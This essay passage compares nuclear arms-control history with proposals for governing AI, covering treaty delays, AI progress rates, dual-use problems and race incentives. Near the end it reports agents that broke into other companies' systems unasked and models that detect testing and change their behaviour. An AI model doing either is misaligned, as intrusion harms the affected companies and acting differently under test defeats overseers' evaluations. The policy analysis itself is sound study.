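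In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman credit the United States and the Soviet Union, which they say worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb and used the treaty to do it. In their account, each had reasons to restrain its allies but would hesitate if the other was arming its allies. Once both held back, each could press its allies to forgo the bomb without falling behind the other. Robichaud also describes a "tacit partnership" that began before the treaty.

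The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together, and by 1973 they were comparing lists of exports to control. But they could not stop Israel, India and Pakistan from building bombs, even though Israel and Pakistan were friendly with the United States for much of that time.

Alliances reduced the need for a bomb. Countries under American protection could expect the United States to deter an attack on them, and after India's test in 1974 Washington renewed its guarantees to European and Asian allies without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies. South Korea's restraint depended on the American guarantee. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, and stopped when Washington called the whole alliance into question.

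The record of coercion is more mixed. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq greatly expanded its secret programme after the attack. UN sanctions did not stop North Korea. Robichaud thinks sanctions are mainly useful for deterring countries that have not started a programme. This is plausible but very hard to measure, because a government that quietly decides against a bomb leaves little evidence.

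Many governments may not have wanted nuclear weapons enough to build them. About a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued them from the 1950s onwards, and Robichaud argues that most decided the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Sweden scaled back its programme in the 1960s, before the NPT existed, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. Robichaud says the bomb has little military or political value for most countries today.

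These causes also work together, which makes it hard to say how much restraint each explains. A government might put the benefit of a bomb at 10 and the cost at 4. An alliance alone would reduce the benefit to 6, which still exceeds the cost, so the government would build the bomb. It would also build the bomb if inspections and export controls alone raised the cost to 7, because the benefit would still be 10. With both, the cost of 7 would exceed the benefit of 6, and the government would not build it. In a country like this, neither the treaty nor the alliance alone explains the restraint, because both were necessary.

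The NPT probably reduced proliferation, but mostly in combination with alliances and pressure from the superpowers. Without them, the treaty would probably have achieved little in its first twenty years, when several of the countries most interested in a bomb were not members.

### What this costs the historical reply

The historical reply rests on the premise that states brought nuclear technology under control. That premise holds in the looser sense of control, meaning common rules and inspection, but those rules are only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb.

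Governments could copy the NPT for AI more easily than they could recreate the conditions around it. The United States could offer West Germany protection in place of a bomb, but countries want AI for medicine, business and government as well as for defence, and a military guarantee would not replace most of that. Low demand for nuclear weapons also helped limit their spread, but low demand will not help much with AI. A government could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear electricity, whereas the most capable AI models are both the dangerous product and the profitable one.

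The NPT also did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. If the main danger from AI comes from the most advanced developers, the relevant precedents are the treaties in which the superpowers limited themselves, and those treaties are in worse condition than the NPT.

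### No limits on American and Russian arsenals

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The two countries now have no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but finds little agreement on what a new treaty might contain.

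Moscow had proposed that both countries respect the old limits for another year. At the NPT conference in May, according to Flatoff and Kimball, Russia and China regretted that Washington had not taken the chance to negotiate a successor agreement. The United States wanted talks that included China. Sun Xiaobo, a Chinese official, replied that China had no interest and that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. By late September, talks between Washington and Moscow had still not begun. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes a Kremlin spokesman who expected any negotiation to take a long time.

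The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but set no date for it. They announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Vladimir Putin admitted that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it.

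China argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A limit set now could either leave it permanently behind or permit it to build up to their level. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds, and a country that thinks it is behind in AI would likewise object to a limit.

### A third failed review of the NPT

NPT members spent four weeks in New York in April and May 2026 trying to agree on a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut his draft from 13 pages to eight to leave them less to disagree about. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the draft forward.

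Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the review process. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* points out that three review conferences in a row had never failed before. The next conference is in 2031.

Some of what happened in New York fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments out of the draft. They still have a common interest in keeping their own weapons, but their interest in policing other countries looks weaker. Moscow was one of the two governments that kept the system going during the Cold War, yet negotiators dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. South Korea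 and Japan were unhappy about the omission.

People disagree about how much the failure matters. Viet called it "disastrous for this regime". BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that the treaty was supposed to link restraint by some countries to disarmament by others, but members increasingly treat these obligations as separate. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) replies that the lack of a final document is the wrong measure, because a very large share of members showed real commitment to the treaty.

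The second view has more support so far. The treaty remains in force without a final document, as it did after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and no member has left since North Korea. But a country losing faith in the NPT can start by refusing inspectors, as Iran has, or by bargaining for enrichment, as Saudi Arabia has. NTI warns that the political conditions behind the treaty no longer exist and that it would be extraordinarily hard to rebuild. If NTI is right, supporters of an AI treaty cannot assume that the great powers would accept in 2026 the kind of agreement that the superpowers accepted in 1968.

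### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have added very little since. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

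Xi visited Washington in late September. Each government then announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

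The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed guardrails for AI were good. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this agreement would work.

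Unless it explains what "involved" means, a promise to keep a human involved in strikes could mean that a person must approve each one, or only that a person switches on a system that then chooses its own targets. American and Soviet negotiators spent about two years on the meaning of "control" in the first article of the NPT.

The incident channel resembles the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, but the hotline came with a signed memorandum that specified the cable's route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The sentences the American and Chinese governments published in September do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as agents broke into other companies in the summer of 2026, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether it was under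 attack. The channel also would not require either country to slow down, which is probably why they could agree to it.

A treaty with limits would be harder because the two governments interpret each other's motives so differently. Asia Times describes Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was winning. They expected more American restrictions regardless, and thought these would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. An American proposal to cap computing power would therefore risk the same reception as the Baruch Plan, particularly if the United States kept its lead in chips.

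The AI race today differs somewhat from the nuclear situation in 1946 because the United States has no monopoly. Chinese developers are months behind, whereas the Soviet Union in 1946 was three years from its first test. China and the United States already have far more computing power than anyone else. In that respect they are more like the superpowers of the 1960s, which were well ahead of the countries they wanted to restrain.

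But it isn't clear that the United States and China want to restrain anyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be and what each would gain from holding back. In the 1960s Moscow feared a West German bomb and Washington feared a Chinese one. Today Washington and Beijing are both looking for foreign customers for their AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the same Asia Times article, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, which helps them win users abroad.

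An AI version of the NPT's first article would forbid the United States and China to hand over the weights of dangerous models. This would affect American companies relatively little, since the leading ones mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers. Chinese companies would have to stop publishing the weights of some of their best models. The Chinese government might accept this if it came to fear what others could do with those models, much as the Soviet Union began to support IAEA inspections once it worried more about a West German bomb than about Western inspectors.

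## The two decades between Hiroshima and the NPT

The Soviet Union opposed the IAEA's first inspection rules in 1961 and began supporting them in 1963. Much of the progress in nuclear governance had to wait for governments to change their minds like this. The IAEA was founded nearly 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the test ban came after 18 years, and the NPT opened for signature after almost 23. Critics can therefore accept that states overcame each obstacle and still object that they took too long, because a two-decade process would not help much if AI could become extremely dangerous within a few years.

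### What happened in the meantime

The table shows how far the arms race had gone by each date. The warhead figures up to 1963 come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, and the 1965 figure is the sum of the national totals in Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The test counts are sums of the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | States that had tested a bomb | Warheads in the world | Tests since 1945 |
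|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1947 | 1 | 32 | 3 |
| 1949 | 2 | 236 | 7 |
| 1951 | 2 | 665 | 25 |
| 1953 | 3 | 1,557 | 54 |
| 1955 | 3 | 3,267 | 94 |
| 1957 | 3 | 7,124 | 182 |
| 1959 | 3 | 16,553 | 298 |
| 1961 | 4 | 26,647 | 372 |
| 1963 | 4 | 33,977 | 600 |
| 1965 | 5 | 37,591 | 718 |

The warhead totals are estimates. Atomic Archive's figure for the American stockpile in 1955 is about a fifth lower than CNDP's, but both sources show tens of thousands of warheads by the mid-1960s. By the end of 1968, states had conducted 937 nuclear tests. Israel had secretly built a bomb in 1967, as Robichaud notes in Asterisk, so six states had nuclear weapons when the NPT opened for signature.

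Earlier agreements would have prevented less of this than the table suggests. The NPT put no limit on the superpowers' arsenals, and the world total kept rising after all three agreements were in force, peaking at more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s (Kristensen and Norris, 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*). An earlier NPT might not have stopped new nuclear powers either, since France and China refused to join until 1992 and Israel has never joined.

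The delay to the test ban did clearer harm. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 455 of the 528 atmospheric tests in the Arms Control Association's count, all before the ban. Eisenhower had proposed most of the eventual treaty in April 1959. If Khrushchev had accepted, and both sides had kept to it, they would have avoided nearly all the atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962, which produced about 60 percent of the yield of all atmospheric tests in history. Von Hippel put the eventual victims of atmospheric testing at 1.3 to 5.2 million. If the harm is proportional to yield, the tests of those two years account for roughly 800,000 to 3 million of them.

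### How much was luck

The superpowers also came close to nuclear war during these years. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, the B-59, surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board the submarine, later recalled that the captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Others who served in the same group of submarines have questioned how close the captain came to firing.

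President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). This was a personal impression, but Kennedy knew more about the American side of the crisis than almost anyone.

We can infer little about how likely nuclear war was from the fact that none happened. Suppose the annual risk was constant from the first Soviet test in August 1949 until the NPT opened for signature about 19 years later. If the risk was 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period was 83 percent. At 3 percent a year it was 56 percent, and at 5 percent it was 38 percent. Peace would not have been very surprising in any of these cases, so we can't infer from it that the long delay was safe. A delay of the same length with AI might end differently even if the risks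 were identical.

However, the slowness of the treaties did not cause the missile crisis, because none of the three agreements would have stopped the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba. Even the NPT allows a nuclear power to station weapons on an ally's territory as long as it keeps control of them.

The crisis instead helped bring about the test ban. Some critics object that nuclear governance advanced only in response to crises, and that waiting for crises would be disastrous for AI. Backovsky and Bryson answer that nobody can prevent every mistake, and that learning from one is not a poor outcome. That is true of mistakes people can recover from, but relying on a crisis to persuade governments would be reckless if people might not recover from the first serious one.

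### Where the time went

The delay looks different if we separate the years before serious talks began from the time spent negotiating. The figures below run from Hiroshima to the date each agreement opened for signature. Ratification took another nine months for the IAEA, two months for the test ban and 20 months for the NPT.

| Agreement | Before serious talks | Talks | Share of the time before talks |
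|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 8 years 4 months, until Eisenhower's speech in December 1953 | 2 years 11 months | 74% |
| Test ban | 13 years 3 months, until October 1958 | 4 years 9 months | 74% |
| NPT | About 20 years, until 1965 | About 3 years | 87% |

The starting dates are debatable. Governments negotiated over the Baruch Plan from 1946, though neither superpower seems to have wanted what it offered. Asterisk dates serious work on the NPT to 1965, but Ireland had been campaigning for such a treaty since 1958.

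Counting from Hiroshima also makes governments look slower than they were. There were no civilian power reactors to inspect in 1945, and few people worried about fallout until the Castle Bravo test in March 1954. Governments signed the test ban nine years and five months after Castle Bravo, and about half of that time passed before talks began. Whichever starting date is used, governments spent a lot of time not negotiating.

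Governments could write an agreement quickly once they wanted one. The envoys in Moscow finished the test ban in ten days, using a draft that the Americans and British had published eleven months earlier. The UN General Assembly unanimously backed the NPT's two central promises in 1961, more than six years before the treaty was ready.

Technical problems explain more of the delay. Disputes about how to detect hidden explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes held up a complete test ban for years, but the partial ban that governments signed did not require settling them. Khrushchev still took more than four years to accept a partial ban, and by then the Soviet Union had learned to test underground, so it had less to give up.

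Most of the remaining delay came from governments that did not yet want the agreement on offer. The NPT became possible only once the United States was willing to drop the NATO nuclear fleet, which it did after China's first test made proliferation seem more urgent. The test ban came only after both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened them. Faster diplomacy would not have made any of this happen much sooner.

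AI diplomacy has so far followed a similar pattern. Sam Altman suggested an IAEA for AI in May 2023. By December 2026, about three years and seven months later, the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. It took the same time to get from Eisenhower's speech to a working IAEA. The comparison is a little unfair, because Altman runs a company and Eisenhower ran the country with the most nuclear technology. That difference is important because the nuclear talks became serious when a superpower proposed them, and the White House currently opposes new global governance of AI.

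### How fast AI is improving

Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the team examined Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

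The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.) Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

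If the central estimate is right and the pace holds steady, a negotiation as long as the NPT's would span six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Progress could also keep speeding up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. According to Lorica, METR's researchers found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but this is weaker than evidence that it will continue.

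Another way to measure the pace is by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "time horizon" as the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work on its own. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a task that takes an expert two hours.

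METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

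The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is equivalent to about five months of improvement if horizons double every four months.

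### Doublings in 3, 12 and 23 years

If d is the doubling time in months, a period of T months contains n = T / d doublings, and a time horizon of L₀ grows to:

L = L₀ × 2^n

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thought it could measure reliably with its earlier set of tasks. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours. The column for an eight-month doubling time shows what would happen if progress were half as fast.

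| Period | Nuclear equivalent | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 8 months | Horizon at the 4-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Negotiating the NPT | 9 | 4.5 | About 4 working years |
| 12 years | Hiroshima to the IAEA | 36 | 18 | About 550 million working years |
| 23 years | Hiroshima to the NPT | 69 | 34.5 | About 4.7 billion billion working years |

The three-year figure is startling but possible. It describes an AI system that succeeds half the time at a project that would take one expert four years. The 23-year figure is absurd. The world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would need more than a billion years to finish a task that long, so no one could ever set such a task or time a human doing it.

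The bomb itself shows how badly this kind of extrapolation can fail. The largest explosion grew from about 15 kilotons at Hiroshima to 15 megatons at Castle Bravo, a thousandfold increase in under nine years, or a doubling about every ten months. Anyone who extended that trend to July 1968 would have predicted a bomb of more than a million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in October 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons. Engineers could have built bigger ones, but armies had little use for a bomb that was too heavy to deliver. AI companies don't have a similar reason to stop, since more capable models are usually worth more to them, but they could run short of money, chips, electricity or good ideas.

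It is also unclear how much progress a doubling represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Later doublings may therefore represent more progress than some early ones did, and they may not continue at the same rate.

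Progress is also slower on work that is hard to check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Dangerous abilities that are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer, could improve much faster than the judgement needed to run a research programme.

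A 12-year timetable would still be too slow for AI. Even if the length of tasks that AI can do doubles only every eight months, it would grow by a factor of more than 20 in three years. Negotiators who began with today's models in mind would be signing an agreement about very different ones. Technical change was less of a problem for the test ban, because a ban on explosions in the atmosphere works equally well for any size of bomb.

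### Can governments move faster this time?

Backovsky and Bryson agree with the critics that the world cannot wait 12 years for control of AI. They suggest founding an agency before there is a treaty for it to enforce, but this approach was not quick in the nuclear case. The IAEA was running less than four years after Eisenhower's speech, but it did not approve its first safeguards rules until just over seven years after the speech, or about 21 doublings at the four-month rate. Those rules covered only small reactors. An AI agency could start with far more expertise, since it could hire people who already test models, but it would still need its member states' permission to inspect.

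Robichaud argues in Asterisk that weak first rules for AI are no reason to despair, because governments can tighten them later. The NPT supports this, but he also says that building a stronger system took three decades and shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Weak rules are better than none, but governments can't rely on them alone if the most dangerous models may arrive within a few years.

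Negotiators today also have templates that their predecessors lacked, including the nuclear treaties and complete drafts such as MIRI's. These could save months of drafting, but the main delay before the NPT came from governments waiting for one another to change course, and templates would do little to shorten that kind of wait.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a good test of how much fast negotiation can achieve. Governments started negotiating it in 1994 and opened it for signature in September 1996. The talks were fast partly because negotiators could build on a large body of seismology and several earlier treaties and, more importantly, because most of the nuclear powers had already stopped testing or were about to. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France finished in January 1996 and China on 29 July, eight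 weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

Thirty years after it opened for signature in 1996, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It has nevertheless helped establish a strong norm against testing, as the Arms Control Association argues. The association counts only ten tests since the treaty opened, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. An AI agreement could likewise influence behaviour before it entered into force. But the leading AI developers are nowhere near finished developing their technology, so their governments would have to give up much more than the nuclear powers did in 1996.

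### An agreement that only buys time

An agreement might be easier to reach if it were temporary. A government risks less by accepting limits for two years than by accepting them permanently, and researchers could use the time to make AI safer. Finke recommends a fixed-term limit on the computing power used in training. At the start, the members would set up an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit once the term ended. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies how to tell when the goal has been achieved and the treaty can end.

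Members could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this figure because the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to respond. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice. This would give other countries longer to react when a member leaves, but would make some governments less willing to join.

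The pause in nuclear testing that began in late 1958 was a temporary agreement of this kind. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing within months of Eisenhower's offer, without a treaty or inspectors, and the pause lasted almost three years. This shows that rivals can quickly restrain themselves when each can see whether the others are doing the same.

The yearly test counts are less encouraging:

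| Year | Tests worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 |
| 1958 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 |
| 1961 | 71 |
| 1962 | 178 |

All three tests in 1960 were French. The other nuclear powers rushed to test before the pause, and the two superpowers caught up afterwards. There were 368 tests from 1958 to 1962, compared with 275 if the 1957 rate had continued. The pause certainly didn't reduce testing below its earlier rate over those five years, but the comparison doesn't prove that it backfired, because testing was already increasing and might have grown even faster without it. Warhead production continued while none of the nuclear powers was testing. The world total rose by 5,840 between the 1958 and 1959 counts, or 16 a day.

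Finke expects a similar problem with AI. If companies were confident that governments would not renew the limits, they could use the time to prepare for a burst of development once the limits expired. The members would need to watch for stockpiled chips and unfinished data centres, and to agree early on what would follow the limits. In 1958 the three governments left that question to the negotiations, which were still deadlocked when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

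Finke also assumes that the signatories regard the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. If they did, they could probably agree on a temporary limit quickly. In the nuclear case, the longest step was getting rival governments to see a common danger and want the same thing done about it.

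## Claimed differences that nuclear history does not answer

Nuclear negotiators had to deal with leaked knowledge, private industry, disputed dangers and resistance to inspection, so defenders of the nuclear comparison can cite that experience when critics raise the same problems about AI. The experience is less helpful in answering critics who say that useful and harmful AI are inseparable, that there is no clear line in AI that rules could forbid crossing, that AI systems can act against the people who build them, or that a lead in AI could leave rivals defenceless.

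### Useful and harmful AI are hard to separate

Klyman and Piliero point out that an AI system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a system that writes a company's mass emails could just as easily write disinformation. They see no capability that a government could remove to leave only the peaceful uses.

Röhrlich's answer is that nuclear technology had no ready-made line either, so governments had to negotiate one. Enrichment supports her. Engineers measure the effort it takes in units of separative work. To turn F kilograms of uranium into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, a plant must do this much:

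work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the original uranium, the product and the waste. The table shows, for each lower enrichment level, the share of the work needed to reach 90 percent that a plant has already done. The figures are for a plant that starts with natural uranium, leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste and reuses the leftovers from later stages.

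| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Power reactor fuel | 78% |
| 20% | Upper limit for low-enriched fuel, used in some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched uranium before the attacks of June 2025 | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

A country that enriches uranium for ordinary reactor fuel has done more than three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, using the same machines. Governments could not derive a limit on enrichment from the physics. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets no limit.

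Röhrlich is right that governments can control a technology that has no natural dividing line, but they still need a limit that inspectors can measure. For nuclear technology they can use uranium enrichment levels, but there is so far no equivalent measure for AI.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why countries let inspectors look so closely at nuclear plants. It compares 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use each one. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn many unrelated secrets when the technology is everywhere. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they do only a few things, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be everywhere and its military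 and civilian uses to be hard to tell apart, a combination they call the "dead zone" for arms control.

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the Cold War. Early military and civilian satellites were easy to tell apart, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites served both armies and businesses. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. During the last attempt, the two governments agreed to intrusive inspections under the 1987 missile treaty, so hostility alone does not explain the failure.

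This is probably the best argument against applying the nuclear model to AI, though it rests on few cases. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, not including AI, and put only five in the dead zone. Inspections would also reveal less if developers trained their most advanced models in data centres used for nothing else. Hatz describes a related proposal by Hickey (2024) for engineers to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

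Better monitoring tools may not solve the problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that AI that helps inspectors spot a banned training run would also help them use the same records to work out a laboratory's other secrets, such as how often it runs experiments. The laboratory would then want to hand over less, which would leave inspectors less certain that it was complying.

### What a treaty would prohibit

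If AI's value rises by degrees, as Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers, it is hard to say what a treaty should prohibit. The NPT could prohibit one thing, acquiring a bomb, and a nuclear test was strong evidence that a country had done so. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, there will probably be no comparable evidence of the first superintelligent system. People might take some time to realise that it existed.

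The nuclear threshold was not always clear, as Israel's secret bomb showed, and the superpowers had no natural threshold when they limited their own weapons. A country with 1,551 deployed warheads is about as dangerous as one with 1,550, and a test of 151 kilotons is much like one of 150. Negotiators chose round numbers that both sides could check, and an AI treaty could do the same.

Governments could choose between several kinds of prohibition:

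| What the treaty prohibits | Nearest Cold War precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute limit | The 150-kiloton limit on tests | Developers can achieve more with the same compute each year |
| Large training runs that nobody declared in advance | Advance notice of missile launches | It gives warning but does not slow anyone down |
| Models with a named dangerous ability | The NPT's ban on acquiring bombs | Testers may miss the ability |
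| Particular uses, such as attacks on power grids | The Incidents at Sea Agreement | Others can respond only after the damage |

Daley examines the second option, which requires the least of governments that are still competing. The United States and China could keep training larger models but would have to tell each other first. He thinks this could appeal to both as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did would not want to warn its rival.

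Because AI's value increases gradually, rivals can also tolerate some cheating on a treaty, though Horowitz and Kahn do not spell this out. A government that secretly trains a slightly better model gains only a little, far less than one that secretly builds its first bomb. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case one secret project could be decisive. A treaty would then have an obvious thing to prohibit, but outsiders might not see a country getting close to it.

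### Systems that act against their developers

The Modern War Institute article finds no nuclear equivalent of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system's aims match those of the people responsible for it. Uranium does not pursue goals, and even the automatic doomsday device that people feared in the Cold War would have been a simple machine.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why training does not solve this problem. Developers reward a model for behaving as they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour during training. The model may then act differently in situations its developers did not foresee. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 did so although nobody had asked them to.

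Nuclear material stays where it is if a government is honest and guards it well, but a government could declare every AI chip, obey every limit and still lose control of a model. Inspectors would have to examine the model as well as the government's conduct. A plutonium sample gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present, but Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

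The closest nuclear comparison to losing control of AI is a reactor accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring countries to report accidents that might affect their neighbours. Nobody wanted another Chernobyl, and reporting an accident would require little sacrifice. Nobody wants to lose control of AI either, but preventing it might mean giving up an advantage over a rival.

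A simple example shows when a shared fear would help. Suppose that a country gains 20 by winning an AI race and loses 20 by coming second, and that each country has an even chance if both race. Suppose also that developers might lose control if anyone races, and that this would cost each country 1,000. The table gives one country's average result:

| | 1% chance of losing control | 10% chance of losing control |
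|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +10 | −80 |
| Its rival races alone | −30 | −120 |
| Both race | −10 | −100 |

When the risk is 1 percent, the country does better by racing whether or not its rival races, so it would be tempted to break any agreement. When the risk is 10 percent, it does better by holding back, provided that its rival does too. If the rival races, the country still prefers to race, because the danger is the same either way and holding back would also mean coming second.

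*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which making the disaster worse does not make a country wait longer before launching its AI. Waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster, assuming the rival will launch its own anyway. A shared fear can therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but each government still needs to know that the other is keeping it.

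Both governments would also have to consider losing control worse than losing the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. In the example, a country that would gain 200 by winning and lose 200 by coming second would race even at a 10 percent risk of losing control.

Rivals who fear the same accident could also share safety technology, as the United States did with coded locks for nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that Ding (2024) found that cooperating on more complex nuclear safety technology required much more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Methods for controlling advanced AI will probably be complex, and the companies that develop them may not want to explain how their models work.

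### A lead that leaves rivals unable to retaliate

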